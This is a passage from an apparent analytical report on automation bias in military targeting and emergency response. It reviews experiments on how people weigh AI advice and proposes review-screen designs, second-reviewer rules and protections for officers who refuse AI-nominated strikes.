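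Patriot missile crews made the opposite mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame a chain of human and machine failures. The system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones failed, and the crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings. A British military inquiry into the loss of the Tornado noted that the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, so it is hard to say how much of their reliance on it was automation bias and how much was obedience.

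Crews need to be able to tell right outputs from wrong ones. They wouldn't learn this by studying only the Patriot cases, which would lead them to doubt their screens, or only the Vincennes, which would lead them to believe their screens. Several research teams have tested how well people can tell the difference.

### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 students, and then 423 American adults online, to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried, with no time limit. A robot agreed or disagreed with their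 answer, they answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

The robot's advice was random. Participants did not know this, although the robot had told them it could make mistakes. The students' first answers were right 72 per cent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell to 54 per cent. When it disagreed with the online adults, their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. When the robot agreed, almost everyone kept their first answer, so the advice did no harm. Because the robot disagreed in half of the rounds, overall accuracy fell less, to roughly 63 per cent for the students and 53 per cent for the adults.

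The robot's appearance had little effect on how persuasive it was. A life-sized humanoid in the room swayed people no more than the same figure on a screen, and even a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box changed people's minds 65 per cent of the time.

Changing one's mind was more reasonable than these figures suggest. Suppose a participant is right 70 per cent of the time and believes the robot is right 80 per cent of the time. If they disagree and only one can be right, she should put the chance that it is the robot at 63 per cent (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, against 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14), and so she should switch. The online participants did rate the robot as better at the task than themselves. Their mistake was to believe this without evidence, and they couldn't check it because nobody told them after each round who had been right. Many reviewers of target nominations have the same problem,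 since they seldom learn whom a strike killed.

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task was not particularly stressful and did not resemble how armed forces identify targets. They also tested nobody with military expertise.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn used a task closer to a real military job. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times without a time limit. In the next ten rounds, part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to identify it. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

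Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Those who knew least about AI and had used it least switched after about 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25 per cent for people with a modest background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete beginners tend to distrust AI, while people who know a little overrate it.

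The curve is plausible, but switching answers is not necessarily a mistake, because someone who moves from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. The upper end of the curve also rests on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents correctly answered both of the survey's questions about how AI works.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for soldiers here, because there was no reason to expect soldiers to identify aircraft differently. Their later study with Samotin casts doubt on this. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets did the same task, and Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could still see the right answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per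 cent of these rounds, and the civilians did so in 9.0 per cent.

Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates are 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex. Cadets switched after 8.5 per cent of recommendations from an adviser described as extensively tested and trained, but after only 4.6 per cent from one described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to how often civilians switched.

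Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that aversion was much more common than bias. This figure probably overstates aversion. Each of the 702 civilians had five easier rounds, and an AI gave the advice in about four rounds out of nine, so there should be about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice. The paper counts 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice confirmed the person's first answer. A cadet who recognised a friendly plane, received matching advice from the AI and kept her answer would then count as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

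The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is a more solid finding, but it may not be due to what West Point teaches about AI. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds they got 77 per cent right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to defend her answer when the AI disagrees. The gap between the groups remained when Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. But a score out of five is a crude measure of skill, since a person who guesses every time will get at least three right half the time. Controlling for it therefore cannot fully remove the effect of skill.

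In the same analysis, neither people's background in AI nor their trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice, which is evidence against the idea that lessons about AI protected the cadets. West Point also selects its students, and the civilians answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. Horowitz thinks the result shows that training could work, but he told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

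### Soldiers who preferred human analysts

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky replicated the interface and functions of a real AI targeting system and tested the replica on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the design, in which soldiers in a simulated scenario assess intelligence about a target from either AI or human analysts.

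Shereshevsky reports that the soldiers were more willing to approve a strike if the information came from human intelligence officers rather than software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave the soldiers more detailed information. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. According to the abstract, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanatory features also led to more thoughtful evaluation of the software's recommendations.

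Shereshevsky uses the result to criticise legal and ethical scholars for claiming that soldiers rubber-stamp AI recommendations. In his view, they have repeated this claim so often that it may become conventional wisdom without evidence. His criticism has merit, because much of the argument about automation bias in war rests on studies of other occupations, while this study tested soldiers using a system very like a real one. He also warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

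The comparison measures only how much officers trust software relative to human analysts, so they could prefer the analysts and still trust the software far too much. Suppose only half of all proposed strikes deserve approval, and officers approve 80 per cent of the strikes proposed by analysts and 70 per cent of those proposed by software. At least 20 of every 100 strikes the software proposes would then go ahead when they should not. Similarly, detail made the soldiers as willing to approve the software's strikes as the analysts', which is an improvement if it helps them see which strikes are justified, but a danger if it makes every strike look better supported.

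### Labels that made no difference

The Australian Army paid for a study of a simpler kind of support, software that draws labelled boxes around objects on a screen. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited 81 trainee officers to act as gunners protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and was to shoot only if the stranger showed hostile intent. Some clips had correct labels, some wrong labels and some none. The first 54 participants saw clear footage. When the labels seemed to have no effect, the researchers darkened and blurred the clips for the other 27.

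The labels still made no statistically significant difference. Participants made the right decision in 78 per cent of the clear clips and 69 per cent of the blurred ones, and most were sure of their decisions even when wrong. Many said they had stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the briefing may have contributed, because it warned participants that labels could be wrong. They also think people tend to prefer their own eyes to an unfamiliar technology.

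Wrong labels did not lead participants astray, but correct labels did not help them either, and some of them badly needed help. In one set of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. According to the researchers' statistical model, with clear footage and a wrong label, participants made the right decision about a stranger in military clothing 94 per cent of the time if he had the rifle, but only 32 per cent if he had the camera, which means about two thirds would have shot the man with the camera. The model's coefficients imply that a correct label would have raised the camera figure only to about 35 per cent. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues infer from other figures that their participants hesitated to shoot, which is hard to reconcile with these estimates.

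Only 27 people watched the blurred clips, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Of these, 45 per cent said that wrong labels had affected them negatively, compared with 34 per cent of those who saw clear footage.

### Why the results differ

| Study | People | Task and time | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students, 423 online adults | Recall whether a photograph showed enemies; no limit | Accuracy before and after random advice | Large drop when the robot disagreed |
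| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Identify aircraft in 10 or 7 seconds | How often people switched | Most switching among people who knew a little about AI |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | The same | How often people followed wrong advice | Cadets less than half as often as civilians |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Judge simulated strikes | Willingness to approve | Human analysts preferred to AI |
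| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Shoot or hold fire in 20-second clips | Accuracy with and without labels | No significant effect |

Differences in what people could see for themselves explain much of the disagreement. Holbrook's participants could look only at a photograph without its symbol, so they had just a faint memory to check the robot against. The cadets at West Point could compare the aircraft with a guide, and the Australians could watch the stranger's hands. People seem to defer to a machine when they have little other evidence. The same pattern appears within Holbrook's experiments, where students who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence in that answer at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who gave in.

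If the captain with the warehouse has only a score and a button, she is in much the same position as Holbrook's students and will probably go along with the software. If she also has that afternoon's drone picture, she is more like the Australian gunners and may ignore the software even when it is right.

The stakes also affect how people treat AI advice, though higher stakes don't always make them more careful. The Israeli soldiers became more reluctant to act on AI advice as the expected harm to civilians rose. Holbrook's participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". Both groups apparently found it harder to accept a machine's advice to kill than its advice to hold fire. This bias would be useful if it held in combat. On the Vincennes, however, the crew believed they were about to die and did not act on evidence from the ship's own system that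 pointed towards holding fire. Fear for one's own life may affect decisions quite differently from fear of killing a stranger, and no participant in these experiments was in danger.

The experiments also contained far more bad advice than a usable system would. In Holbrook's study, the robot contradicted the participant half the time, regardless of which answer was correct, and half the labels in the Australian clips were wrong. Researchers need frequent errors because they would otherwise have to watch participants for weeks to see how they respond to one. But Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. Participants in the Australian study lost trust after one wrong label, but a reviewer whose software has been right 300 times in a row has had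 no such warning. The experiments may therefore underestimate how readily she would accept the next recommendation.

### Stress and fatigue

A short deadline is the easiest kind of pressure to create in a laboratory. In the aircraft survey, people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds differed in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the deadline may not have caused the increase.

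*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a cleaner test, in which pathologists did their own job of assessing medical images, with and without AI and with and without a countdown. Time pressure did not make them accept wrong advice more often, but it did make them move their answers further towards the AI's, so the mistakes they made were worse. For example, a pathologist who would have moved a third of the way towards a wrong estimate might move half the way under time pressure. The AI still improved their performance overall, and time pressure seemed to hurt their performance less when they had the AI. A deadline thus increases both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. The researchers caution that hospital staff are usually short of time because they have too many cases, which may feel different from a countdown. The same caution applies to staff in a targeting headquarters,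 who are also usually short of time because of their workload.

The effect of time pressure also depends on when it occurs. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medical services, summarises earlier research which found that people rely more on AI if they have had little time to look at a case before seeing its suggestion. If they have enough time afterwards, they evaluate the suggestion better and follow it less blindly. The design of the review therefore needs to account for when people have time, as well as how much they have.

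The same paper describes how stress, apart from any shortage of time, takes up attention that people need for thinking, so they may reject correct solutions, decide late or fall back on rules of thumb. This would explain how stress could contribute to both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns, since a stressed crew holds on to what it already believes, whether it expects an attack or has learned to trust the machine. In one study the paper cites, people under high stress still carried out the steps of a well-rehearsed checklist, but they communicated worse and remembered less of the case. Stress affects people differently, depending partly on whether they feel able to cope.

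These experiments offer almost no evidence about fatigue, so an army that used them to plan 12-hour shifts would be guessing. The cadets at West Point typically finished in 12 minutes, and the Australian session took about 20. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note that their participants never got tired, and that some complained the clips were too long and lacked urgency. A tired reviewer might accept more recommendations, because accepting usually takes less effort than checking, or might refuse more if refusing takes a single click and approving requires a written justification.

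### Pressure from above

Participants in these studies had no superior waiting for their answer, and nobody died because of their decisions. Holbrook's team showed participants pictures of children and of the destruction left by a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously, and most said they did. Even so, a student in a simulation destroys no real buildings and does not have to return the next morning to do it again.

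The absence of superiors may be the larger gap. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's standing procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from decisions higher up, and they suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. They apply a similar argument to Gaza. Contrary to what Abraham's sources said, they think that early accounts of officers having only seconds to review Lavender's suggestions were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept. They cite later reporting by the *Washington Post*.

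The aversion that Shereshevsky and his colleagues found does not rule out the reported rubber-stamping. They measured what soldiers are inclined to do when each decision is their own. An officer may distrust the software as much as those soldiers did and still approve its list because her commander has decided that 80 per cent is good enough and wants the list back by midnight.

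## Designing the review so that a person can disagree

Many reviewers are free to refuse a recommendation but still approve wrong ones, because nothing they see gives them a reason to object. Better screen design can help these reviewers, though it would not have helped an officer whose commander had already decided that 80 per cent was good enough. Most of the evidence on design comes from medicine, where researchers can find out which diagnosis was right, and some comes from office work and games, so an army or police force should test these measures on its own staff before relying on them.

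### Forming a view first

Anchoring is less of a danger if a reviewer records her own answer before she sees the software's.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, gave 150 lay people in Spain three mock criminal cases and help from a supposed AI system. In the third case, the system's assessment was wrong and contradicted the witness statements. Of the participants who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66 per cent were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw it first. The first group then saw the assessment and could confirm or change their answers. Only 43 per cent chose the right answer at that step, not significantly more than the other group's 34 per cent.

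Only 25 of the 150 people simply accepted the error, while 67 retreated to a "medium" probability of guilt. Such a retreat could be useful in a review if it triggered another check. The software should therefore keep the reviewer's first answer, and nobody should treat a case as settled if she changed her answer without learning a new fact.

Results from doctors are mixed. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* found that physicians were most accurate, and best at telling good advice from bad, when the advice came after their own diagnosis. In a trial with 70 clinicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found no significant overall difference between doctors who saw the AI's opinion first (85 per cent) and those who saw it after giving their own (82 per cent). On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw it first scored about nine points higher. The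 AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors using it, so seeing its answer early probably did little harm. Doctors in the second group pasted their own answers into the chat, and the AI's opinion, which was meant to be independent, seems to have drifted towards theirs. To keep the two opinions independent, the software's answer has to be fixed before the reviewer's is entered.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice can also make people stubborn. *Who Goes First?* reports that 19 veterinary radiologists who gave their own judgment first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. *The Devil's Advocate*, a study of 30 doctors diagnosing swallowing disorders, found that judging first helped in moderately difficult cases but could hurt in the hardest ones, where experts resisted corrections that threatened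 their professional identity. Judging first also takes time, and *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on emergency medicine, cites an experiment suggesting that giving the advice first may better balance speed and accuracy under time pressure.

Having the reviewer judge the evidence before seeing the software's answer is also harder in targeting than in a clinic. The software nominated everything in the captain's queue, so she knows its answer before she opens the file. Adding a few buildings that the software did not nominate would make "nothing here" a realistic answer, but would require some extra reviews. A detective can judge first more easily, because he can write down what he sees in the shop-camera frame, such as a tattooed hand, before he looks at any candidates.

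### The age of the data and the chance of error

The captain who approved the warehouse needed to know that the image was nine weeks old. The evidence for showing an image's age comes more from disasters such as the Belgrade embassy bombing than from experiments. The quality of the source matters too. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, describes a test in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients, and the software's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 per cent depending on the operator. Five patients is a very small sample, but the test shows why a supplier's overall accuracy figure may not apply to a picture taken through haze.

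The review recommends checking input quality and letting software withhold an answer when the input is unsuitable. A targeting system could likewise be barred from nominating an inhabited area from an image older than a set limit, although this would block some real targets. The limit should depend on what could have changed since the image was taken, because a nine-week-old image can locate a bridge but can't show who is sleeping in a warehouse now.

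A confidence score of 93 per cent means little unless someone has checked whether about 93 in 100 such nominations were right. Even then, the wording matters. In a medical task described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute gave people the same error rate as either accuracy or risk, and found that emphasising the risk protected them better. Replacing the number with vague words does not solve the problem. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on judging whether someone was over 21, people who received verbal advice from an opaque algorithm did not seem to treat it as evidence of any definite strength.

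A count of past mistakes in similar cases, such as "14 of the last 50 were wrong", would be clearer. If the army has never followed up its nominations, the screen should show that instead of a score.

### Explanations

An explanation helps if the reviewer can check it more easily than she could solve the whole problem herself. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under that condition. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) attributes this to people checking when the benefit is worth the effort. The captain can quickly check a box drawn around crates in a picture, but not the statement that vehicle movements are "consistent with storage", which may still make the nomination sound better founded.

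Explanations can raise trust without raising accuracy. *Who Does What?* cites research in which explanations led people to overestimate how often a language model was right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports that dermatologists did no better with explained advice than with plain advice. An explanation may also not give the real reason for the output. CSET warns that language models can fabricate justifications, and a coloured map of the pixels that supposedly mattered can look convincing without showing how the software reached its answer.

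Confidence can rise even when the decision stays the same. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists sometimes changed only how sure they were of a mammogram reading, mainly, they said, because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Links to the original evidence, including any evidence against the AI's recommendation, seem more useful to a person reviewing targets than a paragraph of reasoning.

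### A reason for every approval

Designers can also make people stop and think by asking them for a reason before they approve. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people, three forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of office writing, describes earlier work in which asking users why the AI might be wrong also reduced over-reliance, but users found the most effective designs the most frustrating.

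The effect is unreliable. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three such measures failed to reduce bias among 373 participants, particularly those who disliked effortful thinking. A reviewer on her fortieth nomination may also copy what she wrote for the previous one.

Reviewers should therefore have to explain their decisions in writing only when those decisions can kill or jail someone. The form should ask a question they can answer only by looking at the evidence. "Who could be inside, and how do you know?" is better than a box labelled "justification". Refusing should take no more writing than approving, or a tired reviewer will have a reason to approve.

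### A second reviewer

Berger and colleagues tested a way to use a second person only when needed. A person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, another person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers applied this rule to more than 41,000 existing judgements on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and rearrest. Its answers were correct about 4.5 percentage points more often than those of people who received the AI's advice and then decided, and it needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

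The gain came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers. When the AI was wrong, the tie-break rule did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice. That may be a good trade-off in cancer screening, where a missed tumour is also a disaster, but it is a bad one for approving attacks.

Suppose that each reviewer, working alone, rejects 70 of 100 wrong nominations and approves 90 of 100 right ones, and that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated:

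| Rule | Wrong nominations stopped, out of 100 | Right nominations approved, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 70 | 90 |
| Second reviewer breaks ties with the AI | 49 | 99 |
| Either of two reviewers can stop it | 91 | 81 |

Under the tie-break rule, the first reviewer objects to 70 of the wrong nominations, but the second agrees with the AI on 21 of those. If either reviewer can stop a strike, only the nine wrong nominations that both miss go ahead. This second rule loses more real targets and takes more work. If four in five nominations are right, 100 nominations need about 178 reviews, so the headquarters that could properly review 320 nominations a day would manage about 180.

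The figure of 91 also assumes that the reviewers are independent, but they are not if they look at the same old image. The second reviewer should record her answer before seeing the first reviewer's or the AI's, and should have a different source if there is one. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, experts found four high-risk lesions that the AI had missed, but they knew the AI's outputs, so the study could not rule out that these had influenced them in other cases.

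### When time runs out

Some systems attack unless the operator objects in time. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, calls this a "time-restricted veto". The attack goes ahead if the operator is overloaded, distracted or cut off, whereas a system that requires approval would not attack in those cases.

This default rests mostly on logic, but people's reluctance to admit doubt also supports it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less willing to suspend judgement, even when the advice was wrong and the researchers paid them for accuracy. Reviewers may therefore seldom press a button marked "unsure", so the default has to apply automatically when time runs out. The log should then record the case as unreviewed, not as a refusal by the person on duty.

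This default, like a cap on the flow, lets some real targets escape. It does not suit missile defence or rescue work, where people can die if no one acts.

### Training, and practice without the machine

Reviewers need to know how their particular system fails. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* gives some support for teaching them this through documents. In that 2025 experiment, people searched a map in a game with an AI agent. Those who had read documentation about the agent overrode it more and left it on automatic less than the other groups, and they scored better in the last round. The captain's equivalent would be a short file of the software's real mistakes, such as barns labelled as depots, with the picture for each one.

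General experience isn't enough to protect reviewers from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that were right at first and later sometimes wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. CSET recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination on their system, and that units renew their certification regularly.

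Training should also cover when not to intervene. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. This is a fair objection to the idea that more intervention is always safer. But engineers can test a launch repeatedly against a known right answer, and nobody can test the judgement that an attack is proportionate in that way.

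People who always work with software may lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes, as the crew of Air France 447 showed. They may also start making the same mistakes themselves. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had classified medical images with a biased system repeated its errors when they later worked without it.

Regular practice without the machine is the obvious remedy. It should use old cases with known outcomes, so that reviewers find out when they were wrong. One unaided shift in every 20 would use 5 per cent of a headquarters' reviewing time, equivalent to one of its 20 reviewers. Berger and colleagues cite early evidence from education that AI use harms learning less, and can help it, when people first try the problem themselves. If this holds for reviewers too, having them judge each case before seeing the machine's answer would provide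 some of this practice every day.

### Standing to refuse

A captain with a good screen and good training may still be unable to say no. Her colonel may have praised the nomination at the morning briefing. If she must clear 30 nominations by midnight and a refusal takes ten minutes to write up, each refusal leaves less time for the rest. She also faces blame for delay, because headquarters will hear about soldiers killed by fire from a building she held off striking, while the army may never learn the names of a family killed in a strike she approved. Bode adds that habits can become norms, so if everyone approves in seconds, an officer who takes ten minutes starts to look like the problem.

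Soldiers have a legal duty to refuse orders that are clearly unlawful. That duty gives the captain little protection, because an order to strike a warehouse with a score of 93 per cent doesn't look clearly unlawful. She only has a doubt, which may be mistaken. An army that wants her to act on such doubts has to protect her even when they turn out to be wrong.

Her hold should therefore take effect at once and last until a named superior has looked at the evidence and approved the strike under his own name. He can overrule her but can't make her sign. A hold should count as a completed review, and nobody should set a target for approvals. Her superiors should judge the hold by what she could see at the time. Many airlines treat pilots who break off a landing in a similar way, because a pilot who expects trouble for a cautious decision may press on with a dangerous landing.

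She also needs a way to complain outside her chain of command. CSET proposes a responsible AI officer in each unit, who reports incidents to a higher authority. That officer could receive a copy of every hold that a superior overrules, but should not write the captain's appraisal or answer to someone who does.

This protection would also let a captain hold everything to stay out of trouble, leaving others to do her work or let real targets go. Her superiors can deal with that by examining a sample of her holds and asking what she had looked at, rather than just counting her refusals, which would teach her to refuse less.

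### A method for military teams

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO offer a way to design the whole human-machine team instead of only the screen. In their account, people must make every moral decision, meaning every decision that affects human values such as safety or privacy. A machine may carry out such a decision once people have made it.

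In the first stage, analysis, designers find out what the technology senses and how it learns, then write scenarios with the people who will use it, including some in which things go wrong. Soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians go through these scenarios and mark the points where values conflict. For example, when a surveillance drone reaches an inhabited street, flying low gives a better view but invades people's privacy.

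Designers then settle who decides at each of those points, and when. With **prior control**, a commander sets limits before the mission, such as forbidding low flight over civilians. With **real-time control**, an operator takes over when civilians appear. Van Diggelen and colleagues usually want both, because prior control leaves more time to think and real-time control lets the operator respond to conditions at the time. Designers can also restrict a system to places where its behaviour is acceptable, or ban it if there are none.

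One proposal is to evaluate the system on three measures: whether people feel in control, whether they have the expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and whether they later find the team's decisions ethically appropriate. The designers then revise the system and test it again.

They tried parts of this with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town, searching for explosion victims with unarmed robot dogs. The soldiers wanted control, but not if it meant approving many of the robots' actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. In a workshop on their values a week later, they pointed out that a robot with its camera 70 centimetres off the ground could miss victims whom a standing person would see. The team turned such comments into requirements for the next version, including less communication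 and better information about the robots' locations.

The method's main strength is that it identifies the moral decisions before anyone designs the interface, but its evaluation is weaker. A captain can feel in control while she approves a wrong nomination, and eight people's impressions of an imagined robot do not show whether they would catch its mistakes. Van Diggelen and colleagues also suggest using explanations to prevent too much or too little trust, but the medical evidence provides little support for relying on them. An army could keep their analysis and design steps and give much more weight to the second measure, the ability to decide well.

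### The warehouse on two screens

On the old screen, the captain sees "Ammunition store, 93%", the coordinates and a large approval button. To refuse, she has to phone the operations desk and explain herself. The screen doesn't show the date of the image, and every nomination still open at midnight counts against her.

The new screen opens with two pictures and no score. The words "nine weeks old" run across the satellite image, and "today, 16:10" runs across the drone picture. A question appears below them: "What is this building used for now, and who could be inside?" She sees the cooking fires and the children and types, "Families living here."

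The nomination appears only then. It reads, "Ammunition store, based on the satellite image alone. Of the last 50 nominations from images this old, 14 were wrong." A box marks the crates the software recognised, and she can see that they are missing from the drone picture. Three buttons of equal size let her approve, hold or ask for more information. She presses "hold", and the strike stops. If she had approved it, a major would have looked at the same pictures without having seen her answer or the software's, and he could have stopped it too. If she had done nothing for 15 minutes, the nomination would have lapsed.

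If no drone had flown that day, the new screen would show only the old image, and the approval button would stay locked until someone found a newer one. On some nights, the lock will prevent a strike on a real ammunition store.

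## Directing rescue and aid when waiting costs lives

The captain's new screen blocks a strike if the evidence is old or nobody has reviewed it. A rescue coordinator who followed the same rules would leave people under the rubble while she waited for newer evidence or a review.

How sure a dispatcher needs to be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that refusing a right recommendation does harm B, accepting a wrong one does harm C, and the recommendation is right with probability p. Refusing then does pB of harm on average, and accepting does (1 − p)C, so accepting is better if p is greater than C ÷ (B + C). If missing a cardiac arrest is 20 times as bad as sending an ambulance for nothing, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5 per cent. A dispatcher should therefore act on an alert with a one-in-ten chance of being right, although a police officer could not arrest someone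 on those odds. But C is small only while other ambulances are available. If a false alert takes the last one, C also includes any resulting harm to the next caller.

The time for a check varies from seconds to days, and so does the safest thing to do if nobody decides:

| Use | Rough time | What a person can still check | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | Seconds | Whether the patient is awake and breathing normally | Send the ambulance |
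| Robots in a fire | Seconds to minutes | The camera picture, the heat and the way out | Keep the robot searching, but send no firefighters in |
| Triage of the injured | A minute or so each | Pulse, breathing and bleeding, if someone can reach the patient | Treat the most urgent first |
| Damage maps | Minutes to hours | What the picture covers, and what people in the street report | Start at the top of the list |
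| Aid | Days | The family's situation, by visiting them | Give the aid and check later |

### Alerts during emergency calls

The most careful test of such a system is *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021). It studied software that monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen in 2018 and 2019 and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the software detected a likely arrest, the trial randomized whether the dispatcher saw a warning. Dispatchers could ignore the warning, but if they heeded it, they had to send an ambulance and a doctor at once.

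In the 654 calls where the software had correctly suspected a cardiac arrest, dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent with the warning and 90.5 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The warning did not make them faster, although the software raised its alerts about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrests. The warnings may still help. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of ten percentage points, which was impossible because dispatchers without warnings missed fewer than ten arrests in 100.

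Whether dispatchers should have heeded every alert depends only on the alerts that would have changed the response. About 18 per cent of all the software's alerts were right, well above 5 per cent, but dispatchers recognised most of the arrests anyway, and most of the false alerts concerned calls that got a full emergency response regardless. Heeding every alert would have caught 54 more arrests but required 1,519 extra full responses, or 28 for each arrest. That is worthwhile only if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as a needless response. Many people would say it is, since the patient may die and the extra responses come to about three a day for 1.8 million people. A dispatcher has no time to consider that trade-off during a call, but a health service can debate it for months.

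The Copenhagen software gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so the dispatcher's quickest check was to ask the caller another question. The caller's answer can mislead both the dispatcher and the software. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) cites a later analysis which found that the cardiac arrests the software missed often involved reports of normal breathing, misleading descriptions of symptoms or language barriers.

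Lee and colleagues reviewed research up to August 2026 and found only one other randomised trial. In that trial, dispatchers short of ambulances put the right patient first 68.3 per cent of the time with software and 62.5 per cent without it, but the trial's design put it at high risk of bias. The accuracy of speech software from 2018 is a poor guide to the accuracy of current models. The dispatchers' behaviour is more likely to be similar with current models, because a dispatcher who has her own view of the call still has to be persuaded to accept a better model's advice.

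### Damage maps after earthquakes and storms

In June 2026 two earthquakes struck Venezuela 39 seconds apart. Local mapping specialists started a shared damage map within hours, and two days later colleagues worldwide were working on it around the clock, according to *When Nothing Was Clear, Venezuelans Built a Shared Map of the Damage* (Cox, 2026), published by the mapping company Esri. The charities Catholic Relief Services and Caritas Venezuela used Microsoft's HASTE tool to decide which areas to help first, according to *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (Ya Libnan, 2026), which cites Microsoft.

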